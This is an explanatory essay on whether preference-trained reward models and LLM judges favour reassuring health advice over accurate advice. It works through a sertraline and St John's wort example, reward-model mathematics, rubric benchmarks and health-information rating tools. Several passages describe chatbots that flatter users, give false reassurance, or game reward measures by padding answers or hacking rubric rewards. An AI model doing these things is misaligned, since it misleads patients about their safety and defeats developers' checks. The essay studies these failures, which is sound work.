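# Can preference-trained judges tell accurate health advice from reassuring health advice?

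## How a judge learns from preferences, and what accurate and reassuring mean

Chatbot developers need to score far more answers than people could read, so they use other models for most of the scoring. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to give a higher number to the answer people preferred, then use that number to train a chatbot. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare answers. Both are preference-trained judges, meaning models that score or rank answers by standards learned at least partly from human preferences.

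Health advice is hard for such judges to assess because the people who state the preferences often cannot check the medicine. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites OpenAI's figure that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If a judge scores a comforting answer above a correct one, training a chatbot on those scores can lead it to favor comforting answers too, which would affect everyone who asks it for health advice.

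### One question and two answers

Suppose a person who takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to add St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood. The chatbot could give either of two answers.

Answer A is short and plain. It warns that the combination can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity in the brain. It advises the person to ask the prescriber before adding anything, and not to stop the sertraline suddenly.

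Answer B begins with a kind remark about looking after oneself, then explains under neat headings that the herb is natural and widely used. It does not mention that the herb interacts with sertraline.

The medical facts support Answer A. Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in *What sertraline is for*, tells patients not to take St John's wort with sertraline, and not to stop sertraline suddenly because withdrawal symptoms may follow. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains in *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRI)* that St John's wort also acts on serotonin and may contribute to serotonin syndrome when combined with an SSRI, the class of drug that includes sertraline. The syndrome is rare, but it is a medical emergency and can kill. The NCCIH, the US government's centre for research on complementary medicine, also warns in *Things to Know About St. John's Wort and Depression*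 that taking the herb with certain antidepressants can cause a potentially life-threatening rise in serotonin.

Answer B contains no obvious falsehood, though. An archived US government fact sheet, *St. John's Wort and Depression*, also describes the herb as a wild plant that people have used for centuries. But it then immediately covers serious safety concerns, which Answer B omits.

### Accuracy, completeness and harm

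An answer is accurate if what it states agrees with the best current medical evidence. Answer A and Answer B both do well on accuracy, but they differ in completeness. An answer is complete if it contains what the person needs to act safely, such as warnings and when to seek care.

Completeness in this sense depends on what the person needs to know, not on length. Answer A omits the NCCIH's warning that St John's wort can also weaken birth control pills and some HIV and cancer drugs, but someone who never starts the herb does not need that warning. Someone who began taking it last week needs to know the signs of serotonin syndrome, which Answer A also omits. The NHS lists these as a fast heartbeat, sweating, shaking, twitching muscles and confusion. Whether Answer A is complete therefore depends on whether the person has already started taking the herb, which the question does not say and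 a careful clinician would ask.

Harm by commission is danger from a false or unsafe statement, while harm by omission is danger from leaving out something vital. Answer B could cause harm by omission, because the person asked about safety and will probably take two friendly paragraphs as a yes. Adding a claim that the herb and the tablets go well together would also cause harm by commission.

Physicians who rate chatbot answers make much the same distinctions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions like those patients type into a search engine. Without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer, physicians marked it acceptable or problematic and tagged the problems. Advice to drink salty broth during an illness counts as unsafe, because a caregiver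 might give the broth to a week-old baby. An answer to an alcoholic who wants to quit drinking is missing important information if it doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. A separate tag covers failing to ask a critical question about the patient's history. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so these figures depend on individual physicians' thresholds, and the chatbots date from late 2024.

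*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which news outlets covered in June 2026, reports a study in which 34 people at Pennsylvania State University asked four chatbots everyday health questions in autumn 2024. Nine physicians rated the 212 answers. They judged 76.2% accurate but only 67.3% not harmful, so at least about 9% were rated accurate but still posed a risk of harm. Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots, but a judge that checked only for false statements would miss such answers from any model.

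### Polish and reassurance

Polish means features of form, namely length, layout, fluency, confident tone and citations. Readers take these as signs of care, which they may well be in a doctor's letter. They are weaker signs in a chatbot's answer, because fluent prose takes a chatbot no effort. In February 2025, an audit in the journal *BMJ Open* put 250 questions to five chatbots, using prompts designed to draw out misinformation. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, half of the answers were problematic and a fifth were highly problematic, yet the chatbots expressed nearly everything with confidence and few caveats. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The adversarial prompts probably raised the error rate, as the researchers acknowledge, but readers cannot use tone to tell good answers from bad ones when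 it hardly varies.

Polish can still affect safety. Draelos and colleagues had a tag for poor writing, and one of their examples is an overlong answer with the critical fact at the very end, where the patient is unlikely to see it. A judge that gives credit for clear order is therefore sometimes rewarding a safer answer.

Reassurance needs a similar distinction. It is warranted if the facts of the case justify it and false otherwise, as in Answer B. Draelos and colleagues recount, as an anecdote, a real case in which ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man during a transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke), which delayed his care. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial mentions a more ordinary case, in which a chatbot suggested that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. The heartburn may have been benign,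 but the chatbot had no grounds for reassuring the patient.

Reassurance and accuracy can also coincide. Suppose the same person had asked about mild nausea in the first week on sertraline. The NHS lists feeling sick as a common side effect and says that most side effects should ease after a couple of weeks, so an accurate answer would be calm and friendly, not alarming. The comfort itself may also help, since a longer NCCIH fact sheet, also called *St. John's Wort and Depression*, notes that the way a provider talks with patients may improve their health separately from the treatment. Answer A could keep its full warning and still be kinder, for example by adding that serotonin syndrome is rare and that a doctor can raise the dose if sertraline has not helped enough. A preference for warmth is therefore not in itself a defect in a judge, but it becomes a problem when the judge lets warmth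 make up for a missing warning.

### How a reward model turns votes into a score

To build a reward model, developers first collect comparisons. A rater sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. Each record contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra part that outputs one number, r, which developers read at the end of the answer.

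What links the numbers to the votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It has become the default for training on preference pairs, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). The model assigns every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, rewrites each strength as e^r, so that the scores can take any value. The formula then becomes

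P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty, or loss, is −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected). The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher and large when the rejected answer scores higher.

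Now let 100 raters compare the two answers about St John's wort, and let 60 of them choose B. Write d for r_B − r_A, the gap in B's favour, and start it at zero. Each vote for B pushes d up with a force of 1 − sigmoid(d), and each vote for A pushes it down with a force of sigmoid(d). At the start both forces equal 0.5, so the upward total is 30 and the downward total 20, and the gap grows. It stops growing when the totals match:

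60 × (1 − sigmoid(d)) = 40 × sigmoid(d).

That happens when sigmoid(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a 60 to 40 preference, the answer without the warning therefore gets a reward about 0.41 higher. The gap would be 1.10 for a 75 to 25 split and 4.60 for a 99 to 1 split.

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, because adding ten points to both leaves every probability unchanged. A reward of 3.2 therefore doesn't show that an answer is good in absolute terms. The size of the gap depends on how many raters prefer one answer, not on how much is at stake. Sixty votes in a hundred for a nicer layout produce the same gap of 0.41 as sixty for an answer that omits a lethal drug interaction. The formula also gives every vote equal weight, even if the forty raters who chose Answer A were all pharmacists.

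More data of the same kind does not help either. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which calls the reward model a "learned judge", points out that minimising this loss brings the model's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the distribution of human labels. Ten thousand raters from the same population would only make the estimate of the 0.41 gap more precise. A reward model that fits its data perfectly would predict votes perfectly, but it would predict accuracy only as far as the voters recognised it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also notes that preference data are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematical problems are, because a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

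Unlike the example, real datasets seldom have a hundred votes on one pair. They more often have about one vote on each of a great many pairs, so the network has to find features that explain the votes across all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the Bradley-Terry model is useful for its simple loss but does not capture every source of variation in preferences. If warm, well-ordered answers won most comparisons about recipes and cover letters, raising the score for warmth and order lowers the loss, and also raises Answer B's score on a question about drugs. The mathematics also allows the network to learn to mark down answers that lack a safety warning, if raters regularly did so.

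### How the score trains a chatbot

Once the reward model is ready, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards answers with higher scores. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states the goal as the expected reward minus τ times the distance from the original model, and gives the exact solution:

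new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ).

τ (tau) is the strength of the penalty. The smaller it is, the more training changes the chatbot's answers. Suppose the original chatbot gives only Answer A and Answer B, each half the time. With τ = 1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of B by 1.5, so the trained chatbot gives Answer B 60% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With τ = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the chatbot gives Answer B 98% of the time. Fewer than 2% of users would then get the warning that 40% of raters wanted.

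Actual training only approximates this solution, over an enormous range of possible answers, but it pushes in the same direction. Optimisation can turn a mild majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no fitting of this kind. Someone writes an instruction, such as to rate an answer's medical accuracy from 1 to 10 or to say which of two answers is safer, and the model replies in text. This is more flexible than a reward model's single number, because the person writing the instruction can name the quality that matters, supply a reference answer, and ask for reasons. A judge with enough medical knowledge might spot the missing interaction in Answer B even if most lay raters would not.

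The models that people use as judges are mostly the same chat models that answer the public, and their developers typically trained them on human preferences before release, using the procedure above or a similar one. That training changed what text the models tend to produce, so it could plausibly affect their verdicts, which are also text. It may not, because the training mostly rewarded answers to users rather than grades of other answers. Experiments have to measure how large any effect is.

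### Rubrics and HealthBench

One way to make a judge grade the medical content of an answer is to give it a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. For each criterion, the judge decides only whether the answer meets it.

The best-known example in health is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one criterion worth 7 points, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one worth −8, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" (warfarin is a blood thinner). The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and asking for missing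 context. The criteria cover accuracy and completeness, as well as communication and instruction following.

For the question about St John's wort, a physician might award 9 points for warning about serotonin syndrome, 6 for sending the person to the prescriber and 5 for advising against a sudden stop. The physician might also take away 9 points for claiming that the combination is safe. These weights are invented. Answer A would earn all 20 points, and Answer B would earn none unless the physician had also written a criterion that rewarded a pleasant tone.

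Under positive criteria, an answer loses points for an omission, which a simple vote between two answers may not penalise. Negative criteria are less dependable. Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe content only if a clinician listed that particular error in advance, and there are practically unlimited ways to give bad advice. An answer that recommended a dangerous third remedy alongside the sertraline could keep its full score if no clinician had foreseen it.

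Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 of the HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 mark each criterion as met or not. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that agrees with physicians about as closely as they agree with one another. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. When a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. Part of the shortfall in completeness reflects the format, since a short summary will miss some of what a physician would include. Even so, the summaries resemble Answer B because their omissions outweigh their false claims.

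### Measuring whether a judge agrees with experts

Research on such judges often uses three statistics. A correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relation. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a judge's flags that are right, and recall, the share of cases deserving a flag that the judge catches.

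Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good, which is why researchers also use kappa and F1. In the data of Draelos and colleagues, physicians found 5% of the best chatbot's answers unsafe. A judge that called every one of that chatbot's answers safe would agree with the physicians 95% of the time, but its kappa and its F1 for detecting unsafe answers would both be zero. Agnoli and colleagues report that an automatic scorer of web pages matched human coders on 84% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half.

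Correlation also misses some errors. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them. If the accurate answers in a test are also the well-written ones, a judge that responds only to the writing will correlate with accuracy. Testing on pairs such as Answer A and Answer B, where the plainer answer gives better medical advice, can distinguish that judge from one that responds to accuracy.

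## Three views of whether such judges can be trusted with health advice

Researchers disagree about how a preference-trained judge would score a pair such as Answer A and Answer B. Some expect it to favour the kinder answer. Others expect a strong model to detect the missing warning. A third group expects it to do so only with instructions on what to look for. Several of these arguments come from work on chatbots in general, so applying them to health advice assumes that they hold there too.

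### View 1: the judges reward manner

The manner view is that judges learn from what raters can see, and that lay raters cannot see whether medical advice is right. Its premises are:

1. Most people who compare two health answers cannot check the medicine. They can see tone, length and layout, and whether an answer agrees with what they already believe.
2. Some of their votes therefore go to the more pleasing answer over the more accurate one.
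3. A reward model learns whatever predicts the votes, so it learns to reward manner as well as accuracy.
4. Training a chatbot against that reward amplifies the preference for manner. Developers then use chat models trained in this way as LLM judges.

If these premises hold, a high score shows that an answer would please raters, and someone still has to check the medicine.

The argument does not require raters to be wrong most of the time, because even an occasional lapse could matter once training amplifies it, as with the 60 to 40 vote on St John's wort. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) hold that people and reward models tend to prefer truthful answers, "but not reliably", and that human preferences are only part of the cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth. They want developers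 to go beyond the unaided ratings of non-experts. When they tested human raters, they withheld internet access and fact-checking tools to imitate people overseeing answers in a field they do not know. A lay rater comparing two answers about drug interactions is in much the same position.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest two possible reasons why warmth would compete with truth. People often soften hard facts or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so human writing may link warm language with giving way to the other person. Raters may also "implicitly reward warmth over correctness". Only the second explanation involves preference votes, since a model could learn the link from human writing before anyone had compared two of its answers.

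*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, extends the argument from training to evaluation. It describes a loop in which preference training rewards warmth, and evaluations with a single overall score reward it again. A developer who relied on such a score would think the chatbot was improving while its answers lost substance.

The weakest part of the manner view is probably the inference that raters who know little about medicine will vote badly. A lay rater can see without knowing any pharmacology that Answer A contains a warning and Answer B does not, and a cautious person might choose Answer A for that reason alone. The view is more convincing when two answers confidently contradict each other, or when both leave out the same warning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also narrows the claim, arguing that preference data can contain "localized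 agreement pressure" rather than teaching flattery uniformly. This pressure varies with the subject, the truth of the user's claim and the way the raters worked, so the manner view holds in medicine only if the pressure is strong on health questions.

### View 2: strong judges are good enough

The good-enough view compares judges with the physicians who would otherwise do the grading, who are themselves imperfect. It rests on four premises:

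1. The most capable models know enough medicine to recognise inaccurate or unsafe advice. They learned most of it from text, not from lay people's votes.
2. Physicians disagree with one another, so no judge could agree with all of them. The fair standard is how closely a second physician would agree with the first.
3. By that standard, strong judges perform at or near the human level.
4. Physicians cannot read as many answers as developers need scored. Without judges, most answers would go ungraded.

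To justify using GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, OpenAI compared the model's grades with the level of agreement between doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, concluding that a calibrated jury of models is a "trustworthy and reliable proxy" for expert clinicians in benchmarking. Their jury of three models from different companies scored diagnoses for 300 real cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists scored some of the same diagnoses, and further panels re-scored a sample of 30, which showed how much human experts differ among themselves. Calibration statistically adjusts the jury's scores to the specialists' scale without reversing their order, so a judge can be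 useful even if it is consistently too harsh. Rouillard and colleagues also say that other clinical settings still need testing.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) supports the premise about disagreement. It argues that "much of the agreement ceiling is structural" and that better rubrics alone will not raise it. If so, it would be unreasonable to reject a judge just because it sometimes contradicts a physician.

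But two graders could have the same kappa and one could still be much more dangerous as a source of reward. Physicians' disagreements may go in different directions and partly cancel out over thousands of answers. A judge that favors warm answers errs in the same direction each time, and a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to exploit that. Rouillard and colleagues make their claim about benchmarking, where the models under test have not been trained against the jury. Using the jury's scores as a reward would require a stronger claim.

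Both studies also gave the judges substantial help. GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench answers against criteria written by physicians, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, counts 48,562 of these criteria. Rouillard and colleagues gave their jury the specialists' own diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer. The premise about medical knowledge implies that a judge would notice the missing interaction in Answer B unaided, but neither study shows whether it would. The same evidence therefore also fits the view that judges need written guidance.

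### View 3: judges are reliable only when they apply written criteria

Supporters of the criteria view share the worry about manner, but they blame the question put to the judge. They argue that:

1. A judge that has to say which answer is better must first decide what "better" means, and polish can influence that decision.
2. A specific question, such as "Does the answer warn that St John's wort interacts with sertraline?", leaves polish much less to influence.
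3. People with medical knowledge can write such questions for each case in advance, and give the most weight to those that matter most for safety.
4. A judge that only has to check the list needs less medical knowledge of its own, so even a modest model can grade reliably.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, apply this reasoning to medicine and science. They object that reward models trained on preferences "tend to overfit superficial artifacts", such as length, formatting quirks and the raters' biases. They propose training on rubrics instead. A good rubric, they say, draws on expert guidance, covers the important aspects of quality, including common mistakes, and gives facts more weight than style. Each criterion should make sense on its own, so that a judge without specialist knowledge can check it. They warn that a generic rubric misses what a particular question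 requires. For example, the criterion "contains correct information" leaves the judge to work out which information is correct.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about following instructions in general. It points out that a judge without a list has to choose which aspects of an answer to consider, and proposes replacing that choice with "specific yes/no questions". Each question should be objective and cover only one aspect, because rewarding a bad answer in training often does more harm than failing to reward a good one.

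A checklist protects only against the faults it covers, a difficulty that Draelos and colleagues raised about HealthBench. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a checklist so that an answer is acceptable if and only if it passes every item, a demanding standard in medicine.

A judge's scores also depend on who writes its criteria. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but that is expensive, and both projects that trained on criteria relied mainly on language models to write them. Gunjal and colleagues gave the models reference answers as a substitute for expert guidance. A preference-trained model that favors comforting answers might write "reassures the user" into the rubric, and a judge that applied the rubric correctly would then reward comfort.

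### The factual questions on which the views part

The views overlap, so a person could accept the manner view of ordinary reward models and still expect rubrics to solve the problem, or trust a judge to compare chatbots but not to train one. The answers to five factual questions would help most in choosing between them.

One question is whether well-presented health advice is also more accurate. If clear, well-referenced information is usually correct, a judge that prefers polished answers will often choose the accurate one anyway. That would support the good-enough view and make the manner view's objection less serious. If polish and accuracy are mostly unrelated, the manner view is stronger. So is the criteria view, but only for criteria about medical content, since a rubric that awards points for citations also rewards polish.

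The manner view depends even more on whether people prefer accurate advice. If lay raters reliably do, its starting premise is false, and developers could improve their reward models by collecting more votes, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If lay raters often choose badly, the manner view is stronger, and the remedy depends on why they do. If they cannot tell which answer is right, physicians could replace them, with no need for rubrics. If they recognise the accurate answer and still choose the comforting one, the case for criteria is stronger, because grading against criteria does not depend on which answer anyone likes. The good-enough view depends less on what raters prefer, because it attributes a judge's medical knowledge to the text the model was trained on.

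Raters might prefer warmth without this doing much damage in practice, so whether preference training reduces accuracy is a separate question. A clear drop in accuracy would support the manner view. Steady or improved accuracy would support the good-enough view, since most of the models that developers use as judges have been through such training. The criteria view would gain support if accuracy fell when models were trained on an overall score but not when the reward explicitly included accuracy.

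The evidence on warmth is only indirect, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate warmer versions of existing answers, without any preference votes. Its interpretation is also disputed. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the root cause of lost accuracy is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test tasks. If they are right, developers could keep the warmth and avoid much of the loss by choosing better data, and the manner view would lose one of its main supports.

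The most important question for patients is whether judges agree with physicians about dangerous errors, which a high overall agreement rate can hide. Rouillard and colleagues examine these errors separately, counting a severe-risk error when the specialists rate a diagnosis 1 or 2 out of 5 for patient safety and another evaluator rates it at least three points higher. The good-enough view would gain strong support if judges made no more of these errors than a second panel of physicians. The manner view would gain support if judges missed dangers mainly in warm or polished answers, and the criteria view would gain support if they caught the dangers that a rubric named and missed the others. Even a good result on diagnoses would leave some doubt about advice like Answer B, where the danger lies in an omission and the judge may have no correct answer to compare it with.

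The hardest question for the criteria view is whether criteria still work once a chatbot is trained against them. A judge may apply a rubric correctly to ordinary answers, then fail once a chatbot has had thousands of attempts at finding answers that pass. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* mentions early signs of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives". Three of them also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

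Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can go wrong. First, the verifier, the LLM judge that checks each criterion during training, may give credit that stronger judges would refuse. A better verifier could reduce that problem, which would support the good-enough view. Second, the verifier may be right about every criterion while the answer gets worse in some way the rubric does not mention. That would count most against the criteria view, because a more capable judge applying the same rubric would still give the answer full marks. It would support the manner view if the answers became longer or more polished as they lost accuracy. If neither problem proved serious, that would be the best result for the criteria view, because developers could use rubrics to train chatbots as well as to grade them.

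## The instruments used to rate health information

Researchers have rated health information on the web since the 1990s, when lay readers could see how a page looked but often could not tell whether its medical claims were correct. Chatbot developers face much the same problem today. The questionnaires those researchers devised provide criteria for judging chatbot answers, although most of the criteria do not measure accuracy.

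### Why rating began

In 1997, Impicciatore and colleagues reviewed 41 web pages about managing a child's fever at home. Only four gave full and accurate information, according to *Differences in Perceptions of Health Information* (Gesser-Edelsburg, Abed Elhadi Shahbari et al., 2019). *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information in a Changing Digital Ecosystem* (Keselman, Arnott Smith et al., 2019) describes the review as the first evaluation of consumer health pages to appear in MEDLINE, a large index of medical research. Fever is a common and much-discussed complaint, so the result suggested that information about rarer complaints might be worse.

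Dozens of similar studies followed. Eysenbach and colleagues reviewed 79 of them in 2002, and 55 of the 79 had concluded that quality was a problem. *Conceptual Framework for a New Tool* (Seidman, Steinwachs and Rubin, 2003) lists the criteria those studies used. Technical criteria, such as whether a page named its author, date and sponsor, appeared in 67% of the studies. Accuracy appeared in 59%, so about four studies in ten judged quality without checking whether the information was correct. Completeness appeared in 24%, design in 19% and readability in 14%.

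Researchers also disagreed about what quality meant. Seidman and colleagues wanted to measure a page's accuracy and comprehensiveness. Eysenbach's team, working on a project for the European Union, rejected any objective gold standard and proposed to measure quality against "the needs and preferences of the users". A reward model trained on people's votes measures something close to quality in this second sense.

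### What each instrument measures

The best-known instrument is DISCERN, which a British team developed in 1996 and 1997 for printed leaflets about treatments. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) gives the rules for the instrument's 16 items. A rater scores each item from 1 (the leaflet does not meet the criterion at all) to 5 (the leaflet meets it completely).

Items 1 to 8 concern reliability. They cover whether the leaflet has clear aims, achieves them, is relevant to the reader, makes its sources clear, dates its information, is balanced, lists sources of further help and mentions areas of uncertainty. Items 9 to 15 concern treatment choices: how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what happens without treatment, the effect on quality of life, whether other options exist, and whether the leaflet helps the reader share the decision with a doctor. Item 16 is an overall rating,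 which the handbook calls an "intuitive summary" of the rest.

To earn a 5 for sources on DISCERN, a leaflet must tie its main claims to references in the text and list those references in full at the end. To earn a 5 for dates, it must also date every reference. The handbook warns that neither score shows that the information is true or current, because DISCERN cannot assess accuracy without "checking against other sources". Its designers intended it for people without specialist knowledge, and a lay reader can see that a leaflet mentions risks without knowing whether it describes them correctly. They also left out layout and readability because a well-presented leaflet is not necessarily accurate.

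The benchmarks of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) are much shorter. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) describes four of them. A page should show who wrote it (authorship), where its facts come from (attribution), who owns or funds it (disclosure), and when it was written or updated (currency). It earns one point for each benchmark it meets and none for the others.

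The Health On the Net Foundation launched a code of conduct, the HONcode, in 1996 and used it to certify websites. The code had eight criteria, according to Afsana, Kabir and colleagues (2020) in *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles*. A site that passed could display a badge, so readers didn't have to rate it themselves. But the foundation's staff had to check each site by hand, and check again later in case the content had changed. The foundation stopped certifying sites in 2022, so a badge still on a page is no guide to its current content.

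The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) measures whether people can understand and act on what they read. In *Large language models and child mortality*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the version for printed materials, in which a rater agrees or disagrees with 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability. Each score is the percentage of applicable items that the text meets. A text is actionable if it tells readers what to do, for example by naming concrete steps. Four paediatricians applied the tool to chatbot answers about causes of child death, and the median score was 77% for understandability and zero for actionability.

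Readability formulas need no human rater. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs from the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The formula gives the dangerous error "St John's wort is safe with sertraline" a grade of 2.3, based on seven words and nine syllables. The correction, "St John's wort is not safe with sertraline", has eight words and ten syllables and gets the same grade. *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* also cautions that such scores do not predict what readers comprehend or whether they change their behaviour.

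Other researchers use a clinical guideline or another trusted account of the subject to list what correct advice should contain, then check each page against the list. Fallis and Frické, in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, returned to childhood fever and scored pages for accuracy and completeness this way. This takes far more work than looking for a date, because somebody must write a new list for every topic and revise it when the evidence changes. HealthBench has a separate list for each conversation.

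### Four kinds of criterion

The items in these instruments fall into four kinds, although a few straddle two of them.

| Kind of criterion | What the rater checks | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency marks | Author, date, sources and funding | JAMA benchmarks, much of the HONcode, DISCERN items 4 and 5 |
| Coverage of content | Whether the text deals with a subject, such as risks | Most of DISCERN items 8 to 15 |
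| Clarity | Whether readers can follow the text and act on it | PEMAT, readability formulas |
| Agreement with evidence | Whether the statements are correct | Scoring against a guideline, HealthBench's accuracy criteria |

Agreement with evidence is the only criterion that directly measures accuracy. A page can name its author, cite its sources, and discuss benefits and risks in short sentences but still give the wrong dose. Coverage is a weaker standard than completeness because a text can mention some risks but omit the one that matters to the person asking.

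Keselman and colleagues studied 25 pages from a search for natural ways to reverse type 2 diabetes. Most promised or strongly implied a high chance of complete recovery, which conflicts with medical guidance. Most also gave a biological explanation of how their remedy worked. A rater following the DISCERN handbook could give such a page a high score for describing how the treatment works, because that item concerns whether the page gives an explanation.

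Seidman and colleagues explain the appeal of indirect criteria by comparing websites with hospitals. An inspector can check whether a doctor holds a specialist qualification, or whether patients with diabetes received their yearly eye examination. Qualifications are easier to check, but evidence that they lead to better care has often been lacking. Similarly, naming a page's author or sending the page for review might make its content more accurate, but that has to be shown by comparing these practices with the accuracy of the content, as later studies have done.

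DISCERN's item on balance can still catch some misleading advice, because a rater can notice that a text is one-sided without knowing which facts are missing. Ng, Dzisiak and Saini (2021), in *Cannabis for pain*, used the instrument on 36 websites and found that sites cited studies of benefits while neglecting studies of risks, and promoted cannabis as "natural", implying it was safe. Answer B makes the same suggestion about St John's wort. Websites selling cannabis products or services scored lowest and general health portals highest, so the ratings partly reflected the difference between selling and informing.

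### Answer A and Answer B on DISCERN

The table below scores the two answers about St John's wort and sertraline on six DISCERN items to show what such scores can and cannot detect. The scores are illustrative, and Charnock tells users to apply the whole instrument, never separate items. The last column gives scores for a version of Answer B that adds dated references in the text and in a list at the end, a sentence saying that the herb can relieve low mood, and another saying that it can cause a dry mouth.

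| DISCERN item | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B with additions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4. Clear sources | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5. Clear dates | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 6. Balance | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10. Benefits of treatment | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 11. Risks of treatment | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 15. Support for shared decisions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 7 | 23 |

Answer A, the safer answer, scores higher on these DISCERN items than the original Answer B, even though Answer B is polished. This is mainly because Answer A describes a risk and refers the person to the prescriber.

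The additions reverse the result without making Answer B safe. Item 11 is fulfilled if the text mentions any risk, however small, for each treatment it describes, so mentioning dry mouth earns the same 5 as mentioning serotonin syndrome. None of the added sentences is false, and the references might be genuine, but the person still doesn't learn that the herb interacts with sertraline.

A careful rater might mark down the longer Answer B on item 3, relevance, because the person asked about a combination and the answer discusses only the herb. But a rater who did not know about the interaction might think "widely used" answered the question. A chatbot could easily learn to make the same few additions if developers used these items as a reward.

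### How far raters agree

The handbook's rules leave room for judgement, and the people who tested DISCERN applied them differently. *DISCERN (1999)*, the article that introduced the instrument, reports agreement as weighted kappa, a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For the overall rating, weighted kappa was 0.53 among the expert panel, 0.40 among people who provide health information for a living, and 0.23 among members of self-help groups. Agreement was higher among people with experience of the instrument and professional knowledge of health information, and it varied from item to item.

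Patients were among the intended users, so 0.23 is disappointing. Keselman and colleagues note that results from over 150 published studies suggest that patients and professionals give similar DISCERN rankings. Both findings can be true, because individual lay raters may differ considerably from one another while their average stays close to the professionals' average. A developer who collects one lay rating per answer therefore gets ratings that partly reflect differences between raters.

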